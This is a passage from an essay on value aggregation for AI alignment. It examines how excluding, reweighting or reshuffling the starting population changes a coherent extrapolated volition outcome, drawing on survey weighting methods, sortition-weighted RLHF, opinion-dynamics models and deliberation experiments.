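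The fallback reruns the extrapolation with one group left out, and the AI chooses that group by predicting how people would behave with power. Arbital's claim that others would protect the people left out is most plausible here, because the AI keeps only wishes that include concern for others. The selfish 90% would lose their influence, but kinder people would decide what happened to them. If the 80% in Yudkowsky's example excluded the 20%, the 20% would not have that protection.

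Much would depend on the AI's accuracy. Suppose everyone is either wholly selfish or wholly caring, and the AI misjudges 5% of each kind. Of every 1,000 people, it would keep 95 of the 100 who care about others and 45 of the 900 who don't. Almost a third of the new starting population would still be selfish, which might or might not be few enough to change the outcome.

Retries also give the programmers power. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), and he warns against looking through 16 solutions to find a good one. A leave-one-group-out test with 22 groups produces up to 23 outcomes, including the one where no group is left out. If the programmers could implement whichever they liked best, they would have about 4.5 bits of influence, nearly three times what he would allow.

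## What changes when groups are given different weights?

Leaving a group out gives its members a weight of zero, but most disputes about influence are over how much a group should have, such as whether a small country should count as much as a large one. Researchers may reweight people to make a sample match an agreed population, which is a technical correction. They may also reweight people to give each group the influence they think it should have, which is a moral decision. The arithmetic is nearly the same, so it is easy to present a moral decision as a technical correction.

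### Matching a sample to a census

Suppose a project recruits 1,000 people and too many of them are young. If a census gives the size of every combination of age and residence, researchers can use post-stratification. Each combination is a cell, and everyone in cell *g* gets the weight

*w*g = population share of *g* / sample share of *g*

| Cell | Population | Sample | Post-stratification weight | Share after raking |
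|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35, city | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 24% |
| Under 35, country | 10% | 20% | 0.50 | 16% |
| 35 and over, city | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 26% |
| 35 and over, country | 40% | 20% | 2.00 | 34% |

Post-stratification weights the sample so that it matches the census in every cell. It fails if a cell is empty, because there is nobody to give the weight to. Haziza and Beaumont (2017), in *Construction of Weights in Surveys*, recommend merging cells when some are empty or very small.

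Raking needs less information. It uses only the total for each attribute, here that 40% of people are under 35 and 50% live in cities:

1. Multiply young people's weights by 40/60 and older people's by 60/40, so that the ages match.
2. Multiply the weights of city-dwellers and country-dwellers in the same way, so that residence matches. This pushes the share of young people down to 38.9%.
3. Go back to step 1, and repeat until both totals match.

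After two rounds, the age shares are within 0.1 percentage points of the target. Of all the weights that match the totals, raking finds the ones closest to the original weights, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In the table's last column, raking gets both totals right but every cell wrong by about six points, because the sample understated how strongly age and residence are related and raking preserved this error. Suppose young city-dwellers and older country-dwellers score +1 in favour of policy X and everyone else scores −2. Post-stratification gives a mean of +0.10, so X wins, while raking gives −0.25, so Y wins. If the effects of age and residence simply add together, the two methods give the same mean. The effects of attributes mostly did add together in the European survey, so raking is often good enough.

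### Which population?

Even a routine correction requires someone to decide who belongs to the population. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a million invented profiles of Korean adults with official statistics on sex, age and province. They measured the gap as the share of people who would have to move to a different combination of sex, age and province for the two distributions to match. The gap from the April 2026 population register was 1.81 percentage points. Raking reduced it to 0.73 points, and post-stratification removed it.

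But the official sources also differed. The register includes Koreans living abroad and leaves out foreign residents. The full census does the opposite, and in 2024 it counted about 1.9 million foreign adults. The two sources' figures differed by 1.28 points that autumn, and the register's figure changed by 1.60 points between January 2025 and April 2026. Choosing a different date or definition can therefore change the target by nearly as much as the original error.

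Larger choices about weighting are more obviously moral rather than technical. One person, one vote treats people equally. Equal weight per country protects small nations from large ones, but it gives one citizen of Tuvalu as much weight as well over 100,000 citizens of India. Equal weight per culture might appeal to someone who thinks a moral tradition's size is mostly an accident of history. We can use a census to count how many people each rule would favour, but not to decide which rule is right.

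If groups A to D were four countries, the rules would give these results:

| Rule | Weight of A, B, C and D | Mean | X's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% | +0.10 | 55.0% |
| Equal weight per group | 25% each | +0.50 | 50.0% |
| Weight by the square root of population | 38%, 29%, 21%, 12% | +0.15 | 49.9% |

Some people have proposed the square-root rule as a compromise for international bodies. X always wins under the mean, but under a majority vote it wins, ties or narrowly loses, depending on the weighting rule. Equal weighting raises the mean because it weights D's strong preferences so heavily. It lowers X's share of the votes because A loses 25 points of weight while D, the other group that favours X, gains only 20.

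Another problem with giving each culture equal weight is that the result depends on how someone divides people into cultures. If a scholar classified B as four cultures instead of one, there would be seven groups, the mean would fall to −0.14, and Y would win, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Dividing a group doesn't affect the result under one person, one vote.

Developers can't avoid these decisions by refusing to set weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that training a chatbot on pooled ratings already sets them, based on who the raters are. Someone who supplies ten times as many ratings as another person typically gets about ten times the influence.

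### The cost of unequal weights

Unequal weights make a sample less informative, because the result depends more on fewer people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured this with the effective sample size:

*n*eff = (Σ*w*ᵢ)² / Σ*w*ᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of people when every person has the same weight. To give the four groups equal weight, each member of A must count as 0.5 of a person, B as 0.83, C as 1.67 and D as 5. These weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,000 = 500. Under the square-root rule, people's weights vary less and the effective sample size is 870.

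The formula is an approximation that assumes preferences vary as much among people with large weights as among people with small ones, and that the weights are unrelated to the preferences. If both assumptions held here, the standard error would rise from 0.047 to 0.066. In the invented population, though, everyone in a group agrees. If researchers redraw the sample and recalculate the weights each time, they will always get +0.50, as long as each sample includes at least one person from every group.

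When the starting population is everyone alive, there is no sampling error to increase, but the effective sample size is still a useful measure of how concentrated influence is. Equal weighting makes the mean five times as large, but it also makes each member of D count five times as much, so removing 26 of them still makes Y win. If the researchers recalculate the weights after each removal, the remaining members of D take on the removed members' weight, and the last one left would hold a quarter of the total.

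Weighting a sample to correct a bias can make the estimates less accurate overall. Haziza and Beaumont repeatedly drew 50 units from a simulated population of 1,000, with unequal chances of selection, and estimated the totals of nine quantities. Weighting removed the bias for all nine. But when a quantity's correlation with the chance of selection was below about 0.4, the unweighted estimates were more accurate overall because they varied less.

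Survey statisticians therefore often limit weights, for example to between 0.5 and 2. This would reduce D's weight from 5 to 2. That is reasonable if the 5 was meant to correct for poor recruitment, but if it reflected a decision that every culture deserves an equal say, the limit would quietly override that decision.

### Tipping weights

When people disagree about the right weights, it helps to know whether the disagreement affects the outcome. A group's tipping weight is the share of total weight at which the winner changes, with everyone else kept in proportion. For the mean, it is the value of *t* that solves

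*t* × *ē*g + (1 − *t*) × *θ*₋g = 0

where *ē*g is the group's average preference and *θ*₋g is the mean of everyone else. Without D the mean is −0.105, so D's tipping weight is 0.105/4.105, or about 2.6%.

| Group | Share of people | Tipping weight under the mean | Tipping weight under a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| B | 30% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| C | 15% | 19.0% | 22.7% |
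| D | 5% | 2.6% | none |

X wins as long as D has more than 2.6% of the weight, so someone who thinks D deserves 4% and someone who thinks it deserves 25% can agree on X without agreeing on D's weight. Under a majority vote, X wins whatever weight D has.

Tipping weights also help compare reweighting with harm limits. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, a harm limit has the same effect as giving extra weight to the person it protects. Suppose each member of C loses 2 if X is chosen, and the limit on each member's expected loss is 1. If the AI may choose at random, its best option is to pick X half the time. Without the limit, it would do this only if X and Y were tied, which happens when C's weight rises from 15% to its tipping weight of 19.0%. A designer who promises everyone equal weight and then adds a harm limit has therefore, in effect, changed the weights.

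### Mapping the weights

Changing one group's weight at a time can miss combinations. The next step is to change several together and record the winner for each. With A and B kept in proportion to each other, the mean depends on C's and D's shares like this:

| | C has 10% | C has 15% | C has 20% | C has 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D has 0% | +0.03 | −0.09 | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| D has 5% | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.01 | −0.13 |
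| D has 10% | +0.40 | +0.29 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| D has 15% | +0.59 | +0.48 | +0.36 | +0.25 |

The border between X and Y is a straight line. X wins whenever D's share is more than 0.6 times C's share minus 6.7 percentage points.

Varying the shares of all four groups in steps of five percentage points gives 1,771 combinations. Testing them all takes little computation unless the weights also affect how often people hear one another's arguments, in which case each combination needs its own extrapolation.

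X wins in about 66% of all possible weightings under the mean, and in 50% under a majority vote. The 66% figure assumes that a weighting that gives D 90% is as plausible as one that gives it 5%, and it would change if the weights were described differently, so it should not be read as the probability that X is right. A better sweep starts with a range of weights that people could defend. For example, everyone might accept one person, one vote, while each group's weight could still be a few per cent too high or too low. X's supporters contribute 700 points and its opponents 600. If the first figure is 8% too high and the second 8% too low, the correct totals are about 648 for X and 652 against it, so errors of that size could reverse the outcome.

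### The nearest weights that reverse the outcome

Instead of trying many weights, researchers can calculate the smallest change that produces a tie. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure the size of a change with Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that raking minimises:

*D* = Σ *v*g ln(*v*g / *p*g)

Here *p*g is a group's present share and *v*g its new share. Their *s*-value is *e*⁻ᴰ for the nearest distribution with a mean of zero. It is close to 1 if a tiny change is enough, and close to 0 if the sign of the mean is stable. They show that the search comes down to a single number, *λ*, because the nearest weights always multiply each person's present weight by something proportional to exp(*λe*ᵢ). For groups A to D, *λ* is about −0.046:

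| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present share | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Nearest tie by Kullback–Leibler divergence | 47.8% | 31.5% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| Tie that moves the least weight | 50% | 30% | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The solution in the middle row changes every group's weight slightly, and the groups with the strongest preferences change most relative to their size. The last row uses the measure from the Korean comparison and moves 1.7 percentage points of weight from D to C, about as much as the Korean register changed in 15 months. An ordinary change of that size would rarely go in exactly the direction that hurts X most, so the comparison shows only that a reversal is possible.

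The *s*-value for X's lead is 0.998. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating anything above 0.6 as a sign of instability, though they expect the measure to be more useful for ranking results and say that a threshold should depend on how much change is likely. For votes, 0.6 is very strict. A vote with a share *p* in favour has an *s*-value of 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which falls to 0.6 only with a 90–10 majority, so almost any contested question about human values would count as unstable.

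The usual way to make the test less severe is to limit what can change. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) notes that if any change is possible, a very small one will usually reverse a result's sign. Gupta and Rothenhäusler therefore have a second version in which the groups' shares can change but the mix of people inside each group can't. Suppose C and D live in the same region, whose average preference is −0.5. If weight can move only between regions, a tie requires moving at least five points, from A to B, instead of 1.7. The threshold is higher because the regional test doesn't allow weight to move from D to C, not because X is three times as secure.

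### Turning a lottery into weights

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) is the most direct attempt to reweight the people who shape an AI system. Its method, Democratic Preference Optimization, borrows from citizens' assemblies, which governments often fill by sortition, a lottery with quotas. The researchers started with the 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset whose ratings of chatbot answers they could use, and set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could come within 10% of every quota had 145 people.

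Many different panels of 145 meet the quotas, so the researchers needed a fair way to choose among them. Their lottery makes the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. This gives each person *i* a known probability *π*ᵢ of joining the panel. The researchers then trained models in two ways:

- The Hard Panel method draws one panel and trains only on its members' ratings.
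- The Soft Panel method trains on everyone's ratings and gives each person the weight *π*ᵢ.

This method weights each person in the pool by their chance of selection, *π*ᵢ, whereas survey statisticians normally weight people by 1/*π*ᵢ. In a survey, someone with a one-in-ten chance of selection stands for ten people, and the weight undoes the effect of the lottery. Here the pool is unrepresentative and the lottery corrects for this, so the weights need to reproduce the lottery's effect. Suppose a pool has 900 graduates and 100 non-graduates, and a panel of 100 must include 60 non-graduates. Each non-graduate has a 60% chance of selection and each graduate about 4.4%. Weighting everyone by these chances gives non-graduates 60% of the total weight, as the quota requires.

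A short proof connects the two methods. Let *L*ᵢ be the model's average error on person *i*'s ratings, which training tries to reduce, and let *k* be the size of the panel. Averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw,

E[(1/*k*) Σ *L*ᵢ over the panel] = (1/*k*) Σ *π*ᵢ*L*ᵢ over everyone

The right-hand side is the Soft Panel's training target, so the Soft Panel has the same target as the Hard Panel on average, and it uses all the data.

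The proof is about average errors, so outcomes can still differ. If we draw panels of 145 from groups A to D at random, without quotas, nearly one in five will choose Y. Weighting all 1,000 people by their equal chances of selection always gives X. The average over panels is the same +0.10, but it doesn't show how often a single panel would choose Y.

### Did the quotas help?

Sana and colleagues trained fairly small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained models on all the ratings without weights, and on PRISM's roughly representative sample of 230 Americans. They tested the models against the 75 principles that Anthropic drew from its American participants. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times.

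At every model size, the model trained on the Hard Panel ranked first, followed by those trained on the American sample, the Soft Panel and everyone unweighted, with the untrained model last. At 8 billion parameters, the Hard Panel's model beat the unweighted model in 61.8% of comparisons, but the Soft Panel's beat it in only 52.0%. On a scale where first place is worth four points and last place none, the Soft Panel's average lead over the unweighted model grew from 0.038 to 0.045 to 0.076 as the models got larger.

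At the largest size, the Hard Panel led the Soft Panel by 0.45 points, about six times the Soft Panel's lead over no weighting. This is odd, because the two panels have the same target on average. Repetition may explain it. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the Hard Panel's model saw each of its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the models trained on everyone saw each comparison about twice. The American sample, which was also small, did well too. Retraining both for fewer steps left the order unchanged, but the Hard Panel's model still saw its data about 12 times.

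The result could also be due to luck, since the main experiments trained on a single drawn panel and nobody measured how much results vary between panels. The 1,000 bootstrap redraws resampled GPT-5.2's rankings, so their narrow intervals reflect only variation in the judging. Training on ten different panels would show how much the result depends on who was drawn, and training on ten groups of 145 drawn without quotas would show whether the quotas help. The small gain from the Soft Panel is the clearest evidence so far that reweighting itself helps, because its model and the unweighted one used the same data.

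Also, the quotas matched the panel to American demographics, but only 56 of the 145 panelists were in PRISM's American group, and 27 were in its British one. A British panelist can fill a quota for age or religion without having an American's opinions, and the researchers acknowledge that quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

### People who share a label

Weighting by demographics works only as well as demographics predict what people want. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic errors. The Pew Research Center describes two studies of American online surveys that used volunteer panels, in which demographic weighting often reduced bias only slightly and sometimes increased it.

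*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to predict how people in 131 countries answered survey questions. For each country, the method constructs groups such as older religious women with little education, writes several different viewpoints for each group, and averages the predicted answers. The researchers compared this with writing only one viewpoint per group. Where they could check against real respondents with the same attributes, using several viewpoints reduced the error by 30% for individual groups and by 33% for whole countries.

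People who match on age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity still seem to disagree too much for one viewpoint to describe them well. This evidence is indirect, because a language model wrote the viewpoints, and a single viewpoint may do badly partly because models tend to be overconfident. Removing demographics but keeping the variety of viewpoints generally made the predictions worse, so demographics helped too.

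Wu and colleagues also compared three ways of weighting the groups: by estimated population, equally, and with more weight for smaller groups. Equal weighting predicted national opinion best overall, though it reduced the error by only about 3% at most. The researchers found that it helped because the method made larger errors for larger groups, and equal weighting gave those groups less weight. They say equal weighting is "not a universal fairness rule".

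### Weighting by moral outlook

If demographics are a poor guide to values, a project could weight people by their values directly. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) tested short descriptions of people's values that a language model wrote from examples of their judgements. In four of five datasets, these profiles predicted the same people's other judgements better than demographics did. The exception was a set of American opinion polls in which political affiliation was highly predictive. Combining profiles with demographics generally worked best.

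*ExpertIVS* (2026) had a language model guess people's demographics from descriptions of their values. Average accuracy ranged from 39.5% for Kenyans to 59.2% for Britons. Country was the easiest attribute to guess. The model may have caused some of the errors, but the result suggests that values and demographics are only loosely linked.

No census counts moral outlooks, so researchers would have to take the target shares from another survey, which has its own errors. That survey must be precise enough to show whether D's share is above the tipping weight of 2.6%. If D makes up 5% of the population, a random survey of 1,000 people would typically give a 95% interval of about 3.6% to 6.4%, safely above the tipping weight. With 300 people, the lower end falls to 2.5%, so Y might be the rightful winner. As a compromise, Pew tried supplementing the usual demographics with party, political ideology,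 voter registration and evangelical identity, which large, careful surveys already measure.

Weighting by values can also become circular. If researchers weight people by whether they support X, the share of supporters they choose as the target determines the result. Weighting by broader attributes, such as religion or general values, is safer, but the more closely an attribute predicts support for X, the more the result depends on that attribute's target share.

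People can also misreport their values more easily than their age. If every outlook had equal weight, a member of B who passed as a member of D while still preferring Y would have about six times as much influence as before.

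## Does idealisation shrink or magnify differences between starting populations?

Redrawing, removing or reweighting people changes the input to an extrapolation, and how much this affects the outcome depends on whether reflection shrinks or magnifies the differences between populations. If two populations that disagree today would come to want much the same things, a project could recruit carelessly and still get the same outcome. But if reflection would drive them further apart, a small recruiting error could change the outcome a lot.

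We can express this as a ratio. For two starting populations, P and Q,

ratio = |*θ*P − *θ*Q| / |*m*P − *m*Q|

Here *m* is a population's mean preference for policy X over policy Y today, and *θ* is its mean after extrapolation. Reflection shrinks the effect of who was included if the ratio is below one and magnifies it if the ratio is above one. Suppose population P's mean is +0.30 today and population Q's is −0.10, a gap of 0.40. If extrapolation takes them to +0.15 and +0.05, the gap falls to 0.10, so the ratio is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, and both populations end up favouring X. If it takes them to +0.50 and −0.50, the gap grows to 1.00 and the ratio is 2.5.

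If reflection shifts everyone's views by the same amount, the ratio does not change. For example, if it raised both means by 0.2, Q would switch from Y to X, but the gap would still be 0.40.

The formula uses means rather than winners because whether the winner changes is a poor measure of how far apart two populations ended up. It can't be used when the present means are equal, even though the two populations may still contain very different people. In that case, a better denominator is the share of people we would have to swap to turn P into Q. Results also vary by chance. If two runs on the same people typically differ by 0.10, a gap of 0.10 between P and Q is not evidence that it mattered who was included.

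### What Ben's absence does to everyone else

Yudkowsky wants CEV to extrapolate people who have "grown up farther together" partly for realism and partly because he thinks social forces help make people nicer. He adds that people's extrapolated wishes might exclude some of those forces, such as the most appealing trash-talk television, so the procedure would help determine who influences whom.

When people influence one another, leaving out person *j* changes the mean in two ways:

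*θ*₋ⱼ − *θ* = −(*e*ⱼ − *θ*)/(*n* − 1) + the average change in everyone else's extrapolated preference

The first term is the jackknife formula, which accounts for the loss of *j*'s own preference and shrinks as the population grows. The second term doesn't necessarily shrink, because someone whose argument spreads widely can affect a large share of even a large population.

Suppose that Ben alone, rather than Ben and Carla, makes the argument that moves 60 other members of group A from −1 to +1. Losing Ben's own preference lowers the mean by 0.0009. Losing his argument lowers it by 120/999, or 0.12, which is about 130 times as much and enough to make Y win. Resampling the finished extrapolations would reveal only the drop of 0.0009.

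### Averaging until everyone agrees

The statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of mutual influence in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions, including their own:

new *x*ᵢ = Σⱼ *t*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

The weight *t*ᵢⱼ is how much attention person *i* pays to person *j*, and each person's weights add up to one. If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, and everyone pays some attention to their own opinion, the group converges on

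consensus = Σⱼ *π*ⱼ × (*j*'s starting opinion)

The fixed weights *π* also add up to one, and they satisfy *π*ⱼ = Σᵢ *π*ᵢ*t*ᵢⱼ. People therefore have a large influence on the consensus if they receive a lot of attention, especially from others who also receive a lot.

Suppose Ana and Carla each give half their attention to Ben and half to themselves, while Ben gives half to himself and a quarter to each of them. Solving the equations gives Ben a weight of 0.5 and Ana and Carla 0.25 each. If Ana starts at 0.8, Ben at 0.2 and Carla at 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, one round takes them to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The next takes them to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and they eventually all reach 0.40.

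Now leave each person out in turn, and let the others divide that person's share of their attention in proportion among whoever is left:

| Person left out | Mean of the finished opinions | Result of rerunning the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ana | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Ben | 0.40 | No agreement: Ana stays at 0.80, Carla at 0.40 |
| Carla | 0.40 | 0.44 |

The finished opinions are identical, so a jackknife or a bootstrap of them gives a standard error of zero, but the results of the reruns vary a lot. Even removing Carla changes the result, although she started at 0.40, where the group ended, because without her Ben hears only Ana.

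The model also separates convergence within a population from convergence between populations. If every person has the same weight in the consensus, the consensus is the mean of the starting opinions. Two populations that never meet would then each reach perfect agreement but remain as far apart as they began, which is a ratio of one. Unequal weights can raise or lower the ratio. Moving Ben's starting opinion by 0.3 moves the starting mean by 0.1 and the consensus by 0.15, for a ratio of 1.5. For Ana the ratio is 0.75. In a population of 1,000 where one prominent person has 5% of the weight, changing that person's opinion gives a ratio of 50.

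Separate populations approach each other only if something outside them, such as evidence, acts on both. Suppose that in every round, after averaging with equal weights, everyone moves 5% of the way towards the position the facts support. After 50 rounds, the gap between the populations is less than 8% of its original size.

### People who listen only to those nearby

In DeGroot's model, people keep listening to each other however much they disagree. In a model that Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002, people average their opinions only with those within a set distance of their own. For example, that distance could be 0.5, with three people starting at 0, 0.5 and 1.

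In the first round, the person at 0 averages with the person in the middle and moves to 0.25. The person at 1 does the same and moves to 0.75, while the middle person averages with both and stays at 0.5. The two outer people are now 0.5 apart, close enough to listen to each other, so in the second round all three average together and reach 0.5. Without the middle person, the people at 0 and 1 are too far apart to listen to each other, and neither ever moves.

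The mean is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. But a procedure like CEV, which acts only where wishes agree, would act in the first case and leave both options open in the second. The first case reaches agreement only because of the middle person, who has no direct effect on the mean.

Tiny changes can have large effects in this model. If the third person starts at 1.01 instead of 1, the middle person is just out of the third person's reach and joins the first at 0.25. The median falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which is 25 times the change in the starting opinion. The same model can also shrink differences slightly. Starting the first person at 0.1 instead of 0 raises the starting mean by 0.033 and the eventual consensus by 0.028. The ratio of final to starting differences can therefore vary within one extrapolation, and a test that only compares populations far from any threshold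 could miss the magnification.

Larger populations can be just as sensitive to small changes. With 450 people at 0, 450 at 1 and one in the middle, the middle person slowly draws both sides in, and everyone agrees on 0.5 after 314 rounds. If three more people start at 0, the first round pulls the middle person just out of reach of the people at 1, who then never agree with the rest. The length of the discussion matters too, since even the balanced population is still divided after 100 rounds.

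Real people give reasons, and averaging numbers is a crude picture of that, so these two models show only what is possible.

### Reasons to expect convergence

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why extrapolated wishes might agree more than present ones do. Some disagreements rest on different guesses about simple facts, and others on poor solutions that people would improve with more thought. Some come from impulses that would matter less in the people we wish we were. Because humans share much of their psychology and would hear the same arguments, these corrections might change their wishes in similar ways.

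He also argues that goodwill accumulates but hatred doesn't. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes "add up instead of cancelling out". Whether hatred cancels out depends on who is included, though. Suppose 60% of people belong to one group and 40% to another, and each person wants good things for their own group and equally bad things for the other. The net wish is then to harm the smaller group. If an equal share of each group loves everyone instead, the net wish is to help the smaller group only when these people make up more than a sixth of the population. If the groups are the same size, any number of such people is enough.

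The argument from facts has some experimental support. Colorado Politics (2026) describes a deliberation, reported by the political scientist James Fishkin, in which Republicans' support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many had worried about crime and unpaid taxes, and the discussion included evidence that undocumented immigrants commit relatively little crime and pay substantial taxes. If Democrats' support had been close to zero throughout, the gap between the parties would have roughly halved.

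But correcting mistakes can also uncover disagreements. Suppose two groups oppose a dam. The first has a preference of −0.3, but only because it wrongly believes the dam will raise electricity bills. The second is at −0.5 because it cares about the river. When both learn the truth about the bills, the first group moves to +0.5 and the second stays at −0.5, so the gap between them grows fivefold, from 0.2 to 1.0.

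Idealised populations may be more likely to converge on some questions than on others. Kazeev and Phan expect them to agree about means, since accuracy, competence and predictable rules help with almost any goal. The philosopher John Rawls similarly thought that everyone would want certain basic goods whatever else they wanted. Kazeev and Phan don't extend this to final aims. Even honesty isn't guaranteed, because idealised people might endorse some well-meant deception.

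Populations could also reach the same outcome without sharing the same values. In an example from Sarma's (2017) *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, two people who each want an apple may conflict if there is only one, but not if there are two. A very rich future might therefore satisfy many different starting populations in much the same way. But no amount of wealth satisfies both someone who wants a religion to disappear and someone who wants everyone to follow it.

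### Reasons to doubt it

The argument from shared facts assumes that better information would settle what people ultimately want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts this in *On the limits of idealized values*. He argues that if ordinary knowledge can't settle what to value for its own sake, perfect knowledge can't either. Someone who knows everything still has to decide how to weigh conflicting intuitions, or whether simplicity matters in a moral theory.

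He also worries that the order in which a person reads books or has experiences may greatly change the values they end up with, even if they would eventually read all the same books either way. One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard reading it as brainwashing, but would regard it as a revelation after reading it.

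Each endpoint is stable because whoever reaches it approves of having done so. Carlsmith concludes that this kind of approval is too easy to obtain to show which procedure is right. The same applies to whole populations. If only one of two populations includes the novel's author, that population might settle on egoism and the other on altruism, and each would endorse its own result.

He doesn't rule out convergence, and he expects at least partial patterns among his possible idealised selves. Few of them would devote themselves to maximising helium or eating bricks. The ratio could therefore be close to zero on whether to devote oneself to eating bricks, and well above one on questions where people already disagree.

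Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues go further in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, which describes societies as groups with internal conflicts that "cannot be argued away", held together by ways of managing those conflicts. A later essay by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), calls the opposing assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational people with enough time and information, and no bias or coercion, would eventually agree. The essay compares it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry.

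One of their examples is fairness. People may want to divide things equally, by need, by effort or by social rank, and each idea leads to a different economy. They accept that better information can resolve some disagreements, but cite research suggesting that others remain even when people have more education, information and time to think. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, also doesn't assume that flourishing has one coherent endpoint.

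This is evidence against quick convergence, but weaker evidence about an idealised procedure, which would give people far more information and time. Leibo and colleagues say that whether humanity's long conversation converges is something to study rather than assume. If they are right about fairness, though, an extrapolation that had to choose one principle would mostly reflect how many supporters each principle had at the start.

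Yudkowsky expected reflection to narrow the spread in some cases and widen it in others. Someone unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person, which would narrow the spread. But if someone is unsure what kind of person to become, that uncertainty could widen it by affecting millions of later decisions.

He would also let the AI vary how far it extrapolates until people's wishes agree, and give up if they don't. This could produce agreement within each population while leaving the gap between populations as wide as before, as in DeGroot's model. Two populations might also reach agreement after different amounts of extrapolation, so comparing them would mix the effect of who was included with the effect of how long they reflected.

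A low ratio is possible even when the endpoint is wrong. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of a person on the way to full information, but is in some sense wrong. Every starting population would then reach the same endpoint, and a resampling test would show perfect stability.

### Groups that deliberate in parallel

Organised deliberation is the closest researchers can come to running an extrapolation on real people. Participants receive information, argue and then answer the original questions again. Several groups discussing the same issue roughly resemble several starting populations, though a few hours or days of discussion is very short by CEV's standards.

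In a Colorado experiment, discussion magnified the differences between two populations. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied 63 people from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups drawn from a single city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative. An earlier version of the paper reports that the division between the cities grew significantly, while people within each group came to agree more.

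Averaging can't explain this, since it would have left the cities as far apart as before. A more likely explanation is that like-minded people mostly give one another new reasons for what they already believe. The result suggests that extrapolating one community by itself is risky, but it may not apply to random samples of a mixed population, which would nearly always include people from both sides.

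Larger and more structured deliberations give a different picture. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of the public receives balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small groups and answers the same survey before and afterwards. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, combined 21 of these polls, which gave them 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue. For each pair they measured three changes:

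- Homogenisation is a fall in the standard deviation of the group's opinions.
- Polarisation is movement of the group's mean towards the nearer end of the scale.
- Domination is movement of the mean towards the views of the group's men, or its better-educated or richer members.

None of them was strong or routine. Opinions within each group became very slightly more alike, and the groups' means moved slightly towards the middle of the scale and slightly away from the views of advantaged members. Two groups that start on opposite sides of an issue get closer if both move towards the middle, so the movement towards the middle suggests a ratio a little below one for such groups. But some of that movement would appear without any deliberation if people's first answers contained random errors. A direct estimate would compare how much the groups' means differed before and after deliberation.

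Luskin and colleagues interpret these changes using "full-consideration attitudes", the attitudes people would hold with unlimited information and reflection. These are very close to extrapolated preferences. They argue that good discussion undoes distortions from everyday life, so deliberation should moderate people if like-minded friends and selective news have made them too extreme, but make them more extreme if ignorance and inattention have kept them too close to neutral. The polls fit this explanation, but they can't confirm that people moved towards their full-consideration attitudes, because nobody can observe those attitudes.

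How the discussion is designed seems to matter a great deal. Sunstein (2000), who had argued that group polarisation is a general pattern, accepted that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarise. He credited their distinctive setting, which included materials presenting competing claims. This suggests that the ratio depends on the method as well as the people. Two teams could start from the same pair of populations and find that one format magnifies the difference between them while another shrinks it.

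Comparing groups also requires knowing how often the same group would decide differently if it met again. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, tested this by changing the names participants saw, so that a jury could meet again on a similar case without its members recognising each other. The juries were as consistent as individuals, although earlier research had suggested that social influence would make them less so. This is mildly encouraging for reruns, since discussion need not add much randomness. A good experiment would still convene at least two groups from each population, to compare differences between populations with differences between groups from the same population.

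### Choosing wiser values

Deliberative polls measure how people's opinions change, but not whether people consider their new views wiser. Moral graph elicitation, the method introduced in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), includes that judgement. A chatbot interviews each participant about what matters in a particular situation, such as advising a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and turns the answer into a short description of a value. Other participants then say which of two values is wiser in that situation. Their answers form a network with arrows from each value to those judged wiser.

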